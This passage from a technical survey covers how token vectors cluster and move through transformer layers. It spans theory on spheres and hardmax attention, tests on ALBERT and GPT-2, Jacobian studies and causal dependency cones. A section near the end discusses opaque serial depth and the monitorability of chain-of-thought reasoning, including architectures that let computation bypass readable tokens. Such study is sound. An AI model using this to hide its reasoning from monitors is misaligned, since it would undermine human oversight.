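These bounds are also conservative, and Geshkovski and colleagues suspect that the one for T_1 could be much smaller. In their simulation of five tokens on a circle with β = 4, two tight clusters had formed by about time 9 and lasted until at least time 356. A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes that the groups already exist, so it doesn't explain how they form. Large sets of random points on a circle rarely meet this condition, but simulations that start from such points still show metastable clusters.

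The clusters then merge one pair at a time. A plot of the energy E against time looks like a staircase, with a long plateau for each metastable state and a sudden jump at each merger. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, study the case where β grows with the number of tokens. They find a fast phase in which the tokens collapse onto a low-dimensional subspace, an intermediate phase in which clusters form, and a slow phase in which the clusters merge.

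Rigollet explains that when β is very large, the closest pair merges first while the other clusters barely move. A pair with inner product u takes time of order e^(β(1−u)) to merge. At β = 20, a pair with inner product 0.5 merges about seven times faster than one with 0.4, because e^(20 × 0.1) is 7.4.

### Very many tokens

For a long text it can be simpler to follow the distribution of the tokens than each token separately. Let μ_t(A) be the share of tokens in a region A of the sphere at time t. A token at point x then moves with the velocity

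v(x) = P_x( ∫ e^(β x·y) y dμ_t(y) / ∫ e^(β x·y) dμ_t(y) )

and the distribution obeys the continuity equation

∂μ_t/∂t + div(μ_t v) = 0

This equation means only that tokens move and none appear or vanish, so the share of tokens in a region changes by the net flow across its boundary. It is exact for any finite number of tokens. In the mean-field limit, the number of tokens n goes to infinity and μ_t can be a smooth density.

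If the starting distribution of n tokens approaches some μ_0 as n grows, the distribution at any fixed later time approaches the solution that starts from μ_0. The distance between the two at time t is at most e^(Ct) times the starting distance, where distance means the average amount tokens must move to turn one distribution into the other. Geshkovski and colleagues note that for independent random tokens in d dimensions, the starting distance shrinks like n^(−1/(d−1)). Halving it takes four times as many tokens in three dimensions, but 2^4095 times as many in 4,096 dimensions. The general theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful for finite texts at the dimensions of real models, though other measures of distance can give better rates.

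The exponential growth allowed by the factor e^(Ct) can actually occur. Suppose μ_0 is uniform over the sphere. By symmetry the velocity is zero everywhere, so the mean-field solution never moves. But any finite random sample from μ_0 almost surely collapses to a point, because it is slightly uneven and the unevenness grows. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024) analyse this growth in *Emergence of Meta-Stable Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, for a variant of the model that replaces the softmax denominator with a constant. The initial unevenness is of order 1/√N for N tokens and grows exponentially, so it takes a time proportional to log N to become visible.

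One pattern grows faster than the others, and on the circle it consists of evenly spaced bumps. The analysis proves that this even spacing appears and persists for a while, and simulations show the bumps turning into clusters. The number of clusters grows like √β, so quadrupling β roughly doubles it. This fits two runs on the circle by Geshkovski and colleagues, in which the tokens paused at two clusters for β = 4 and three for β = 9.

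Rigollet also states that the infinite system's distribution approaches a single point at least as fast as e^(−t/100) if β is small enough and the starting density is lopsided, so that its average is not zero. For large β this can fail, and some starting densities on the circle may end in several clusters permanently, whereas the finite system always has a last merger.

If β is fixed, the softmax spreads its weight over more tokens as the text gets longer, and attention turns into plain averaging. Some models therefore let β grow with the text's length n, as β = γ log n. Rigollet analyzes a single attention layer, without the residual connection, for tokens whose pairwise inner products all equal ρ. In the limit of very long texts, the outputs all point the same way if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), and keep the inner product ρ if γ is above it. At the threshold, their inner product is 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ).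 For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is γ = 2, which means a β of about 14 for a text of 1,000 tokens.

### Other weight matrices

In a trained model, the query, key and value matrices Q, K and V are not the identity, but part of the theory still applies. The energy argument holds if QᵀK is symmetric and equal to V, because E can then be defined using these matrices instead of the plain inner product.

Without that condition, tokens can keep moving forever. Suppose the value matrix is a rotation by 90 degrees in the plane and all the tokens sit at one point. The attention update for each token is then perpendicular to the token's own vector, so the whole cluster circles endlessly. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) proves that self-attention can have recurrent motion when the symmetry assumptions fail. It also notes that clustering and metastability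 do not require an energy function, and conjectures that saddle-like sets, such as periodic orbits, could organise the clusters in general.

When tokens do come to rest, their positions depend on the eigenvectors of the value matrix. *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) classifies the resting states of single-head attention and finds some with several distinct clusters. *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (2026) describes two simpler kinds, in which the tokens all lie along an eigenvector v or split between v and −v. It also shows that with m clusters the attention matrix has rank m. We can't tell from a list of resting states which ones the tokens reach, and in the sphere model every state with several clusters is a saddle.

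Alcalde, Riedl and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime*, follow the path tokens take when β is large (low temperature). For a token at x, softmax with a very large β picks out the token y that maximises x · By, where B = QᵀK. If there are tokens everywhere on the sphere, that y points in the direction of Bᵀx, and the token at x receives VBᵀx, up to a scale factor. Over many layers, this acts like repeated multiplication by VBᵀ, which turns almost any vector towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalue.

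Each token should therefore approach its own projection onto the space of those top eigenvectors, rescaled to length one. Alcalde and colleagues bound the distance between this prediction and the true distribution by an expression of the form

√(log(β + 1)/β) · e^(Ct) + e^(−ct)

The second term falls as the tokens approach the predicted state. If β is large, the first term starts small, but it grows and dominates after a time of order log β. The theorem assumes that B is invertible, that VBᵀ is symmetric with a gap below its largest eigenvalue, and that the starting density is positive everywhere.

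In a simulation with 2,000 tokens in three dimensions and β = 30, the top eigenvectors spanned a plane, and the tokens gathered on the circle where this plane cuts the sphere. With a different value matrix, the tokens first gathered on the same circle and then moved to the top eigenvector of V. Alcalde and colleagues conjecture that this late phase also occurs for some other weight matrices. If Q, K and V are all the identity, every direction is a top eigenvector, so the first phase leaves the tokens where they are. This is consistent with the earlier result that two tokens barely moved at β = 9.

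They consider the early phase the most relevant one for networks of realistic depth. That is reasonable in terms of time, because log β is small. But the argument requires a token near Bᵀx for every x, and no text has enough tokens to fill a sphere in thousands of dimensions. They acknowledge that the approximation is poor when the distribution leaves parts of the sphere empty.

The value matrix has an even clearer role when there is no normalisation. In *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023), tokens move freely in space and usually run off to infinity. To see any structure, the analysis divides out the exponential growth that V alone would cause and studies the rescaled tokens z_i = e^(−tV) x_i. Their limit depends on the eigenvalues of V:

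| Value matrix V | Condition on queries and keys | Where the tokens go |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | QᵀK positive definite | For almost every start, the corners of a convex polytope (after rescaling) |
| Largest eigenvalue positive and simple, with eigenvector φ | Qφ · Kφ > 0 | At most three parallel hyperplanes (after rescaling) |
| Minus the identity | QᵀK is the identity | All tokens shrink to the origin |

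In the second case, the tokens cluster only in the direction that V amplifies most, and the theorem does not determine their other coordinates. In the first case, unlike in the sphere model, several clusters last forever. The attention scores depend on the lengths of the vectors, so when the lengths grow like e^t, the scores grow like e^(2t). This is equivalent to β rising without limit, and the clusters stop attracting one another before they can merge.

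### Rank collapse

As Geshkovski and colleagues recount, Dong and colleagues showed earlier, in 2021, that in attention without residual connections, all the tokens quickly gather into one tight cluster. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one.

Two tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with identity matrices and β = 1, show how fast tokens can converge without a residual connection. Attention replaces each token with a weighted average of both. The sum of the two vectors stays the same, but their difference is multiplied by the weight each token gives itself minus the weight it gives the other. In the first layer this factor is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. The tokens are now closer, so the weights are more even and the next factor is 0.11. The third is 0.001. After three layers, the difference is 0.006 percent of its original size.

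A residual connection adds the old vector back. The sum of the two tokens now doubles in each layer, and their difference grows by a factor between 1 and 2. Relative to the sum, the difference falls to 73 percent in the first layer and 65 percent in the second, then hardly changes, because the growing vectors make attention increasingly selective. The angle between the tokens goes from 90 to about 66 degrees and stays there. With normalisation the vectors can't keep growing, and the two tokens eventually merge as they do on the sphere, but much more slowly than without residual connections.

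An MLP can't separate two tokens that have become identical, since it applies the same function at every position. If they still differ a little, it can multiply the difference by up to its Lipschitz constant. An MLP that multiplied small differences by ten would more than undo the factors 0.46 and 0.11 above, but not the factor 0.001. MLPs can therefore delay or prevent a collapse if they act before the tokens are too close. Whether they do so in a particular network depends on its trained weights, and the sphere theorems don't cover this question.

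### Leaders in hardmax attention

In the limit of infinite β, softmax becomes hardmax, which gives all the weight to the tokens with the highest score. Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua (2024), in *Clustering in pure-attention hardmax transformers and its role in sentiment analysis*, used this to describe the final clusters in terms of individual tokens. Their model is discrete, with identical layers and no MLPs. In each layer, token z_i moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the token with the largest inner product Az_i · z_j, or towards the average if several tie:

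z_i → z_i + (α/(1 + α)) · (average of the top-scoring tokens − z_i)

A is a fixed symmetric, positive definite matrix and α > 0 is a step size. The model normalises by dividing by 1 + α. If it projected tokens onto the unit sphere instead, no token would ever move when A is the identity, because a unit vector has its largest inner product with itself.

A token is a leader if, at some layer, its only top-scoring token is itself. It stays in place from that layer on. If the starting vectors are distinct and nonzero, then by the theorem every token converges to one of finitely many points on the boundary of a convex polytope. The corners of this polytope are the leaders' final positions, which they reach after finitely many layers. Any other point that tokens converge to is the closest point to the origin on one of the polytope's faces, with distance measured by A.

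A token that doesn't start as a leader can become one in a later layer. Take z_1 = (−1, 1), z_2 = (0, 3) and z_3 = (12, 4), with A the identity and α = 0.5, so a token moves a third of the way towards the one it follows. Token 1 has inner products of 2 with itself, 3 with token 2 and −8 with token 3, so it moves towards token 2 and lands at (−2/3, 5/3). Token 2 moves towards token 3 and lands at (4, 10/3). Because token 2 has moved away, token 1's inner product with itself (3.2) is now larger than its inner product with token 2 (2.9), which makes token 1 a leader.

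Hardmax clusters never merge, so this model has no metastable states. *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (Alcalde, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet, 2025) connects it to attention with finite β, which the paper models as a random process. Tokens inside the polytope come close to a corner within a constant number of steps, and with high probability they stay there for a time exponential in β before all the tokens collapse. So for large β, hardmax is a good description over any realistic number of layers, even though its final state is wrong.

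Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua also built a small classifier that labels IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, to test whether leaders are meaningful. An encoder assigns a trained vector to each word, eight hardmax layers move the vectors, and a decoder averages them and checks which side of a trained hyperplane the average falls on. The only trained parameter in the layers is the step size α. The dataset has 50,000 reviews, each cut or padded to 128 words, and they used 35,000 for training. On the rest, the classifier was right about 80 percent of the time with two-dimensional vectors and about 90 percent with 16-dimensional ones.

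With two coordinates, one can plot every step. In a positive review that the model classified correctly, the leaders included "amazing", "get", "torture" and "time", and the other words clustered around them. In correctly classified reviews, the most frequent leaders far from the hyperplane included "great", "worst", "waste", "love" and "awful". One can therefore see which words in each review attracted the rest and how they pulled the average to one side, which is rarely possible with a language model.

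The example is less convincing as evidence that the layers themselves find the important words. More than 99 percent of the leaders were already leaders before the first layer, so the encoder selects them. It would be useful to compare a classifier that averages the word vectors without any layers, which might do nearly as well. The filtering also gets weaker as accuracy improves. When the vectors have length 2, an average review has 6 leaders, but at length 16 it has 75, more than half of its 128 words.

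## Do trained language models move their tokens as the theory says?

The sphere model predicts that the angles between a text's token vectors will shrink as the text passes through the layers. One trained model clearly fits this prediction, and another does not.

### Do the tokens gather?

Geshkovski and colleagues gave ALBERT XLarge v2, a trained language model with 24 layers, one randomly chosen paragraph from Wikipedia. At several layers, they computed the inner product of every pair of token vectors and plotted the values as a histogram. The number of pairs with an inner product near 1, meaning that the two vectors point in almost the same direction, grew through the last layer. It grew further when they ran the model for 48 layers instead of 24.

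ALBERT is a favourable test because it reuses the same weights in every layer. Its update rule is therefore the same at every depth, as in the theorems, and we can extend the run by applying the rule more times. ALBERT also has no causal mask, since it fills in missing words rather than writing text from left to right. Its normalisation is close to the sphere model's because the learned factors that multiply the coordinates are almost equal, with a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008.

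ALBERT has several attention heads and MLPs, which the theorems leave out, so the match was not guaranteed. But the histograms come from a single paragraph of input text, and there are none from an untrained ALBERT for comparison.

GPT-2 is a harder test, because it writes text and has different weights in each of its 12 layers. Farid ran 20 prompts through it and measured how far the tokens agree in direction:

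ρ = | (1/n) Σ_i x_i / |x_i| |

This is the length of the average token vector, after each vector is scaled to length one. It equals 1 if the vectors all point the same way and is close to 0 if their directions cancel. Its square is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself.

With random weights, the tokens gathered as the theory predicts. Over the twelve layers, ρ rose from 0.19 to 0.80, so the average cosine rose from 0.04 to 0.64. In the trained model, ρ was already 0.81 before the first layer and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

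Training discourages a full collapse in GPT-2. The model is trained to predict the next token at every position, and if all positions ended with the same vector, it would make the same prediction everywhere. Farid suggests that the learned matrices and the MLPs might also work against clustering, much as coupled oscillators synchronise less easily when each has its own natural frequency, but hasn't tested this.

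The two versions of GPT-2 differ in their starting token vectors as well as their layers, so comparing them doesn't show how much each contributes. Sending the trained starting vectors through random layers would separate the two effects. It is also unclear how much of the gathering in the random network comes from attention. The hidden units of GPT-2's MLPs have a positive output on average, so a random MLP makes unrelated vectors more alike even without attention.

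ρ also can't show whether the tokens form several clusters. It is 0.71 both for two tight, equally large clusters at a right angle to each other and for a loose cloud of many tokens in which every pair is 60 degrees apart. Farid's result is evidence against convergence to a single point in GPT-2, but it leaves open whether the tokens form the separate, long-lasting clusters that the theory predicts at moderate depth. A histogram of all token pairs, like the one for ALBERT, would be more informative.

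The average cosine can also be misleadingly high, because a large component shared by every token vector makes all the cosines high even when the rest of the vectors have nothing in common. Trained GPT-2 seems to have such a component from the start, since its token vectors already point in similar directions before the first layer. Subtracting the shared component first would avoid this problem when repeating the test.

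In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) report a different kind of convergence in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 1.5B. They averaged each prompt's token vectors into one vector and found that the vectors for prompts on similar subjects, such as animals, moved closer together in the middle and later layers. Averaging removes the differences between tokens, so this result can't show whether the tokens of one text cluster. One figure caption also describes its data as mock data, so I don't rely on the paper's numbers.

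### The path of a single token

Other studies follow only the last token of each text, whose final vector determines the next word. They can test whether paths are smooth and whether the layers resemble each other, but not how tokens affect one another.

*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) recorded the last token's vector before every attention step and every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B, for 1,000 Wikipedia passages. This gives 64 points per path. Across passages, a typical coordinate's values at consecutive points had a correlation above 0.8, even in the earliest layers, and this correlation rose with depth. Some of the correlation is built in, because each layer adds its output to the existing vector.

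The cosine between successive vectors also rose with depth, while the steps became longer, with the fastest increase in the last third of the model. Both can happen together because the residual stream grows, which fits Rigollet's result for models that normalise before attention.

Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each coordinate against its rate of change. They compare the resulting loops, an average of 10.7 per curve, to unstable periodic orbits. But any quantity that keeps rising and falling traces loops in such a plot, so the loops mainly show that the coordinates fluctuate.

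In another experiment, they replaced the vector partway through the model with points from a grid and tracked its path through the later layers. After a replacement at layer 7, 15 or 23, the path tended to return towards the original one, which they call attractor-like behavior. After a replacement at layer 0 or 31, it often ended far away. The layer 31 result is unsurprising because hardly any layers remained. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one prompt and a two-dimensional view of a 4,096-dimensional space.

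In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for regularities across many paths. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and followed the last token of each through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. The paths formed a tight bundle. After every layer, they kept only the 256 of 1,024 directions in which the bundle varied most. The model's predictions stayed fairly close to the originals, diverging from them about a tenth as much as predictions for unrelated texts diverge from each other. The important directions rotate slowly with depth, so the same 256 would not work for every layer.

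They then predicted the vector τ layers ahead with a formula that is the same for every text:

x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t, τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w

R(t) contains the main directions of the bundle after layer t, Λ stretches the vector along them, and w is the error. The errors were close to Gaussian, and their variance grew by about 20 percent per layer. In an untrained GPT-2, the paths were straight and nearly parallel, and the error formula failed. With only layers 13 to 24 reset, the tokens stopped travelling at layer 12 and then scattered around that point. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models followed the trained pattern, except at the last layer in Mistral and Llama 3.2.

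Sarfati and colleagues turn this into a stochastic differential equation. In such an equation, the error starts at zero and grows with the number of layers ahead. But in their fitted formula, the error's size depends only on the target layer, so predicting layer 20 from layer 19 is as inaccurate as predicting it from layer 12. The "noise" looks more like a lasting difference between texts than a random walk. The bundle also isn't a cluster in the theorems' sense, because its tokens come from separate texts and never interact.

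*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) comes closer to testing the assumption of identical layers. Kayal and Dashti looked for a single matrix A such that h(l+1) ≈ A h(l) at every layer. Their method, dynamic mode decomposition, approximates the Koopman operator, which describes a nonlinear system by a linear rule acting on functions of its state. They fitted a separate matrix for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, using 100 questions per subject.

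In Qwen2.5 3B, which has 36 layers, the average error was 18.4 percent of the length of the vector. Kayal and Dashti also report the "variance explained", which is one minus the squared error:

| Step | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Into layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Between layers 3 and 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

Six other Qwen and Llama models had the same profile. The 0.99 is easy to reach in a middle layer, because the vector changes little there. On five of the subjects, the matrix had an error of 19.0 percent, compared with 24.5 percent for predicting no change, so one matrix for all layers captures some of the movement but misses most of it. A nonlinear version of the method had an error of at least 64 percent. Since that is also worse than predicting no change, it doesn't show that the layers are linear. The evidence is firmer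 that the first and last layers differ from the middle ones, which agrees with the angles that Liu and colleagues measured in Pythia.

The path also contains some information about whether an answer is right. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara et al., 2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B questions with right and wrong answers attached. But simple properties such as the path's speed, acceleration and curvature did not predict correctness consistently across tests and models.

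Damirchi and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on the steps of every token through every layer of Llama. After training on one set of science questions, it averaged 79.3 percent on eight other benchmarks, compared with 70.5 percent for a linear classifier that used one middle layer. With only the last token's steps, the network averaged 73.7 percent, so the other positions contributed. The steps may not be the main reason for the improvement, since the same network reached 83.6 percent with the raw vectors. Its score of 96.9 percent on the yes-or-no benchmark BoolQ is also odd, because it scored only 85.1 percent when they trained it on BoolQ itself.

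### How layers stretch and turn small changes

Besides following a vector's path, we can use the Jacobian to see what happens to a small change in the vector. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. The first two have 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, and Gemma has 42 layers and vectors of length 2,560. For OLMo, they also computed Jacobians with the random weights from before training, which helps separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

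They took the last token's vector from 1,000 Wikipedia passages and ran it through an isolated copy of each layer, as if the text had only one token. Their Jacobian therefore does not measure transfer between positions. It also differs from the within-position Jacobian of the running model, because a lone token attends only to itself, whatever its query and key, while a token in a real text divides its attention among itself and earlier tokens.

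For each layer, Fernando and Guitchounts averaged the 1,000 Jacobians and computed the eigenvalues of the average. A real eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales vectors along a particular line, and it is negative if the matrix reverses them. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair describes a plane in which the matrix rotates vectors while stretching or shrinking them. In every model and layer, about 98 percent of the eigenvalues were complex. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers route information through rotations.

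The 98 percent figure can't support that conclusion by itself. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has about √(2 × 4096/π) ≈ 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99 percent of its eigenvalues are complex. The count also doesn't measure how much each pair rotates vectors. The pair 1 ± 0.001i counts as complex, though it turns them by only 0.06 degrees.

The change from early to late layers is more informative, and it concerns a property called non-normality. A normal matrix has eigenvectors at right angles to one another, so it can't stretch any vector by more than its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. A non-normal matrix can stretch some vectors much more than that. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) sends (0, 1) to (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long, even though its only eigenvalue is 0.5. The stretching comes from the entry 10,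 which adds ten times the second coordinate to the first.

Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 directions in which the results come out. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The averages were:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo before training | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
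| OLMo after training | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

So the early layers of trained models tend to read from some directions and write to others, more than the late layers do. Another measure of non-normality, which is 0 for a normal matrix and at most 1, fell from 0.91 to 0.47 in Llama. The OLMo comparison suggests that training creates much of the non-normality in the early and middle layers, while the late layers are already nearly symmetric before training.

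The paper misleadingly describes Llama's early layers as near-pure rotators. A pure rotation stretches all directions equally, but these layers stretch some directions about a million times as much as others.

The late layers look symmetric mainly because the identity matrix makes up more of their Jacobian. Without the identity, the overlap stays below about 0.20 in every layer of Llama. Fernando and Guitchounts argue that this rules out the identity as the explanation, but they also found that the layer's own part falls from 96 to 52 percent of the size of the full Jacobian, which supports that explanation. The growing residual stream could explain this fall, because after normalisation a change of fixed size has less effect on a longer vector.

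To follow a change through several layers, they multiplied the layers' Jacobians. The product has a list of singular values σ_i, the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular input directions. Effective rank turns this list into a rough count of the directions that dominate:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), with p_i = σ_i² / Σ_k σ_k²

If ten directions come through equally strongly and the rest vanish, the effective rank is 10. If only two come through, with factors of 3 and 1, it is 1.4.

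In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. It was 5.9 for Gemma's full stack. For OLMo's full stack, it was 326 before training and about 42 after, so training accounts for much of the narrowing. Llama's figure of 436 is probably too low, because the calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values, which caps the effective rank at 512. The same cap applied to the full stack of untrained OLMo, so training may narrow the stack by more than the drop from 326 to 42.

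A forward pass can carry more independent features than its effective rank, which Fernando and Guitchounts treat as an upper limit. For example, if a network stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and passes on 1,000 others unchanged, its effective rank is only 2.5, though all 1,001 directions get through. Their calculation also leaves out the information that attention brings in from other positions in a real text.

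They then tested whether non-normality causes the narrowing. The Schur decomposition writes each Jacobian as J = Q(Λ + N)Q*, where Λ contains the eigenvalues, N is the non-normal part, and Q is a change of axes. They kept Λ and Q, changed the size of N in every layer, and recomputed the effective rank of the full stack:

| Model | Without N | With N as trained | With N doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
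| Llama | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Removing N raised the effective rank about sixfold in each trained model and made little difference in untrained OLMo. Replacing N with random numbers of the same overall size gave even higher effective ranks, 216 for Llama and 349 for OLMo. N's effect therefore depends on the arrangement it acquires in training as well as its size.

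Still, an effective rank of about 40 is small for vectors with thousands of coordinates, so in Llama and Gemma the eigenvalues cause much of the narrowing even without N. The test also changes a product of averaged matrices, not the running model, so it doesn't show what the model would predict without non-normality.

Farid used Jacobians that include transfer between positions, treating each layer of two small Pythia models as a map on all the vectors of a 16-token text. Farid found the direction that each layer stretches most and divided the stretching factor by the growth in the length of the residual stream. In the 70-million-parameter model, the result for a typical layer rose from 2.1 before training to 10 after. In the 160-million-parameter model, it rose from 1.8 to 8.8.

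The whole stack changed much less. Without the correction for length, its greatest stretching averaged a factor of 2.4 per layer before training and about 3 after training in the smaller model, and 1.6 before and 1.8 after in the larger one. Two layers that each stretch tenfold combine to stretch a hundredfold only if the second stretches the direction the first produced. During training, the most stretched directions of successive layers became less aligned. Farid used only eight prompts, and the numbers may not hold for large models.

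Fernando and Guitchounts similarly found that in Llama, the strongest output directions of one layer overlapped with the strongest input directions of the next no more than by chance. Aubry and colleagues did find alignment across layers, and more of it in models with better benchmark scores. Both findings can be true, because Aubry and colleagues compared the directions that different layers use rather than one layer's outputs with the next layer's inputs.

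These results don't fit the picture in Fein-Ashley's stability result, where every layer damps every disturbance. They are compatible with clustering, though, because a layer can greatly amplify one direction while shrinking most of the differences between tokens.

### The objection that real networks are short and uneven

The clustering theorems apply to infinitely many identical layers. A language model has a few dozen layers with different weights, so the theorems may not describe how its tokens move.

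Geshkovski and colleagues reply to the concern about depth that the clusters are metastable, so a network of realistic depth would end while its tokens are still in several clusters. On the weights, they report that tokens in simulations cluster in much the same way with generic random query, key and value matrices as with identity matrices.

The reply about depth is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute because it can account for any number of clusters. If a model has none, its run may have been too short for them to form. Several would be the metastable state, and one would be the final state. A run could plausibly be too short, since two tokens at a right angle with β = 9 barely move in 100 units of time. For a sharper prediction, researchers would have to estimate β from a model's weights, estimate how much time one layer represents, and state in advance how many clusters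 they expect.

The random version of GPT-2 counters much of the objection, because its tokens still gathered even though its twelve layers all have different weights, several heads, MLPs and a causal mask. A short stack of unequal layers therefore doesn't by itself stop tokens from gathering. Training changed the outcome, either through the layers or through the starting vectors. Strictly, Koubbi and colleagues' averaging argument for unequal layers also covers only untrained networks.

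On this evidence, the theory describes untrained networks better than trained ones, except for ALBERT. ALBERT's shared weights, lack of a causal mask and different training task could each explain why its tokens cluster after training. Researchers could narrow down the explanation by tracking the full histogram of angles in one text-generating model from random initialization to the end of training.

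## Which positions can influence a given activation at all?

The update rule answers part of this question before anyone measures anything. It computes h(l+1, i) from the layer-l vectors at positions 1 to i, so no later position can affect the result. Each of those vectors depends in turn only on its own position and earlier ones, one layer further down. Following this back to the starting vectors gives a general rule:

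h(l, i) can depend on h(k, j) at an earlier layer k only if j ≤ i

The pairs (k, j) that satisfy this condition form the dependency cone of the activation at layer l and position i. By the same rule, a change at one cell can affect only activations in higher layers, at the same or later positions.

The table shows this for the vector at layer 2 and position 3, in a four-layer model with a five-token text. Cells marked "source" can influence that vector, and the vector can influence cells marked "affected".

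| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | – | – | affected | affected | affected |
| Layer 3 | – | – | affected | affected | affected |
| Layer 2 | – | – | the vector itself | – | – |
| Layer 1 | source | source | source | – | – |
| Layer 0 | source | source | source | – | – |

Half of the other 24 cells can neither influence this vector nor be influenced by it. They include the rest of layer 2, because information can only move between positions by passing through a layer. The cells that can influence the vector form a rectangle rather than a cone, because attention can reach any earlier position in one layer.

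The rule is also a useful check on experiments. If changing token 50 changes an activation at position 40, the code has a bug or the model has no causal mask.

### The last layer

No layer follows the last one, so a last-layer vector can't affect any later position within the pass. During generation, it affects only the choice of the next token, whose starting vector enters at layer 0 of the next position. In a standard transformer, this choice is the only route from the last layer back to layer 0.

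The model carries more than the text from one token to the next. Later positions attend to the earlier positions' vectors at every layer below the last. For example, the vector at layer 20 of one position can influence layer 21 of every later position, whichever tokens the model sampled in between. In practice, the software stores the keys and values computed from these vectors so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

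### How long can a chain of computation be?

Every step between cells goes up one layer, so no chain within a pass has more steps than the model has layers. A longer text gives the model more vectors to compute in parallel but doesn't allow longer chains. If the model computes something at layer 10 of one position, the next position can use it only from layer 11 onwards.

Each layer performs several operations in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts these separately, treating the network as a circuit in which each operation takes at most two numbers. Adding n numbers then takes about log₂ n steps, because many pairs can be added at once. For the language model Gemma 3 27B, the paper gives an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps for a text of T tokens. Increasing T from 1 to 131,072 raises this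 bound by only 340 steps, or 3 percent.

The limit applies only to steps that depend on one another, and a task that looks serial may not need many of them. For example, adding pairs in parallel sums 1,000 numbers in ten rounds, rather than 999 additions in a row. When a task needs more dependent steps than one pass allows, the model has to write intermediate results into the text. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues think chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is worth monitoring. By this argument, long reasoning must pass through tokens, but people may not be able to understand those tokens.

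*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of depth has grown slowly in open models and mostly follows the number of layers. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computation graphs of the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth.

Other designs allow longer chains:

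| Design | Longest chain in one pass or between readable tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer with L layers | L layer steps |
| Looped transformer, which runs the same L layers R times | L × R layer steps |
| Recurrent layers, which pass a state from each position to the next | up to L steps upwards and T steps along the text |
| Latent feedback, which returns a last-layer vector to the input | about L × (number of generated tokens) layer steps |

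Looping and recurrent layers preserve the causal order of positions, while latent feedback changes which activations at earlier positions can influence a given activation. In *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), the input at each new position combines the sampled token with the last-layer vector from the previous position. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) lets layers inside the stack read outputs from the same or higher layers at the previous position. In both designs, the last layer at one position can influence every layer at the next position without going through a token.

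A model's depth also depends on which intermediate results count as readable. DiffusionGemma writes text by revising many tokens at once over repeated steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts DiffusionGemma's depth at 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can read what it passes from one step to the next, and at 28.6 times if they can't.

### Counting the paths

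Within the cone, information can usually take many routes from one position to another. A path is a list of the positions it occupies after each layer. Under the causal mask these numbers can stay the same or rise, but never fall. If the source and target are m positions apart and there are L attention layers, a path divides m moves among L layers, and some layers may get none. The number of ways to do this is

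C(m + L − 1, L − 1)

With three layers and a distance of three, this gives C(5, 2) = 10. The ten paths from position 1 to position 4 are:

| After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | Jumps between positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

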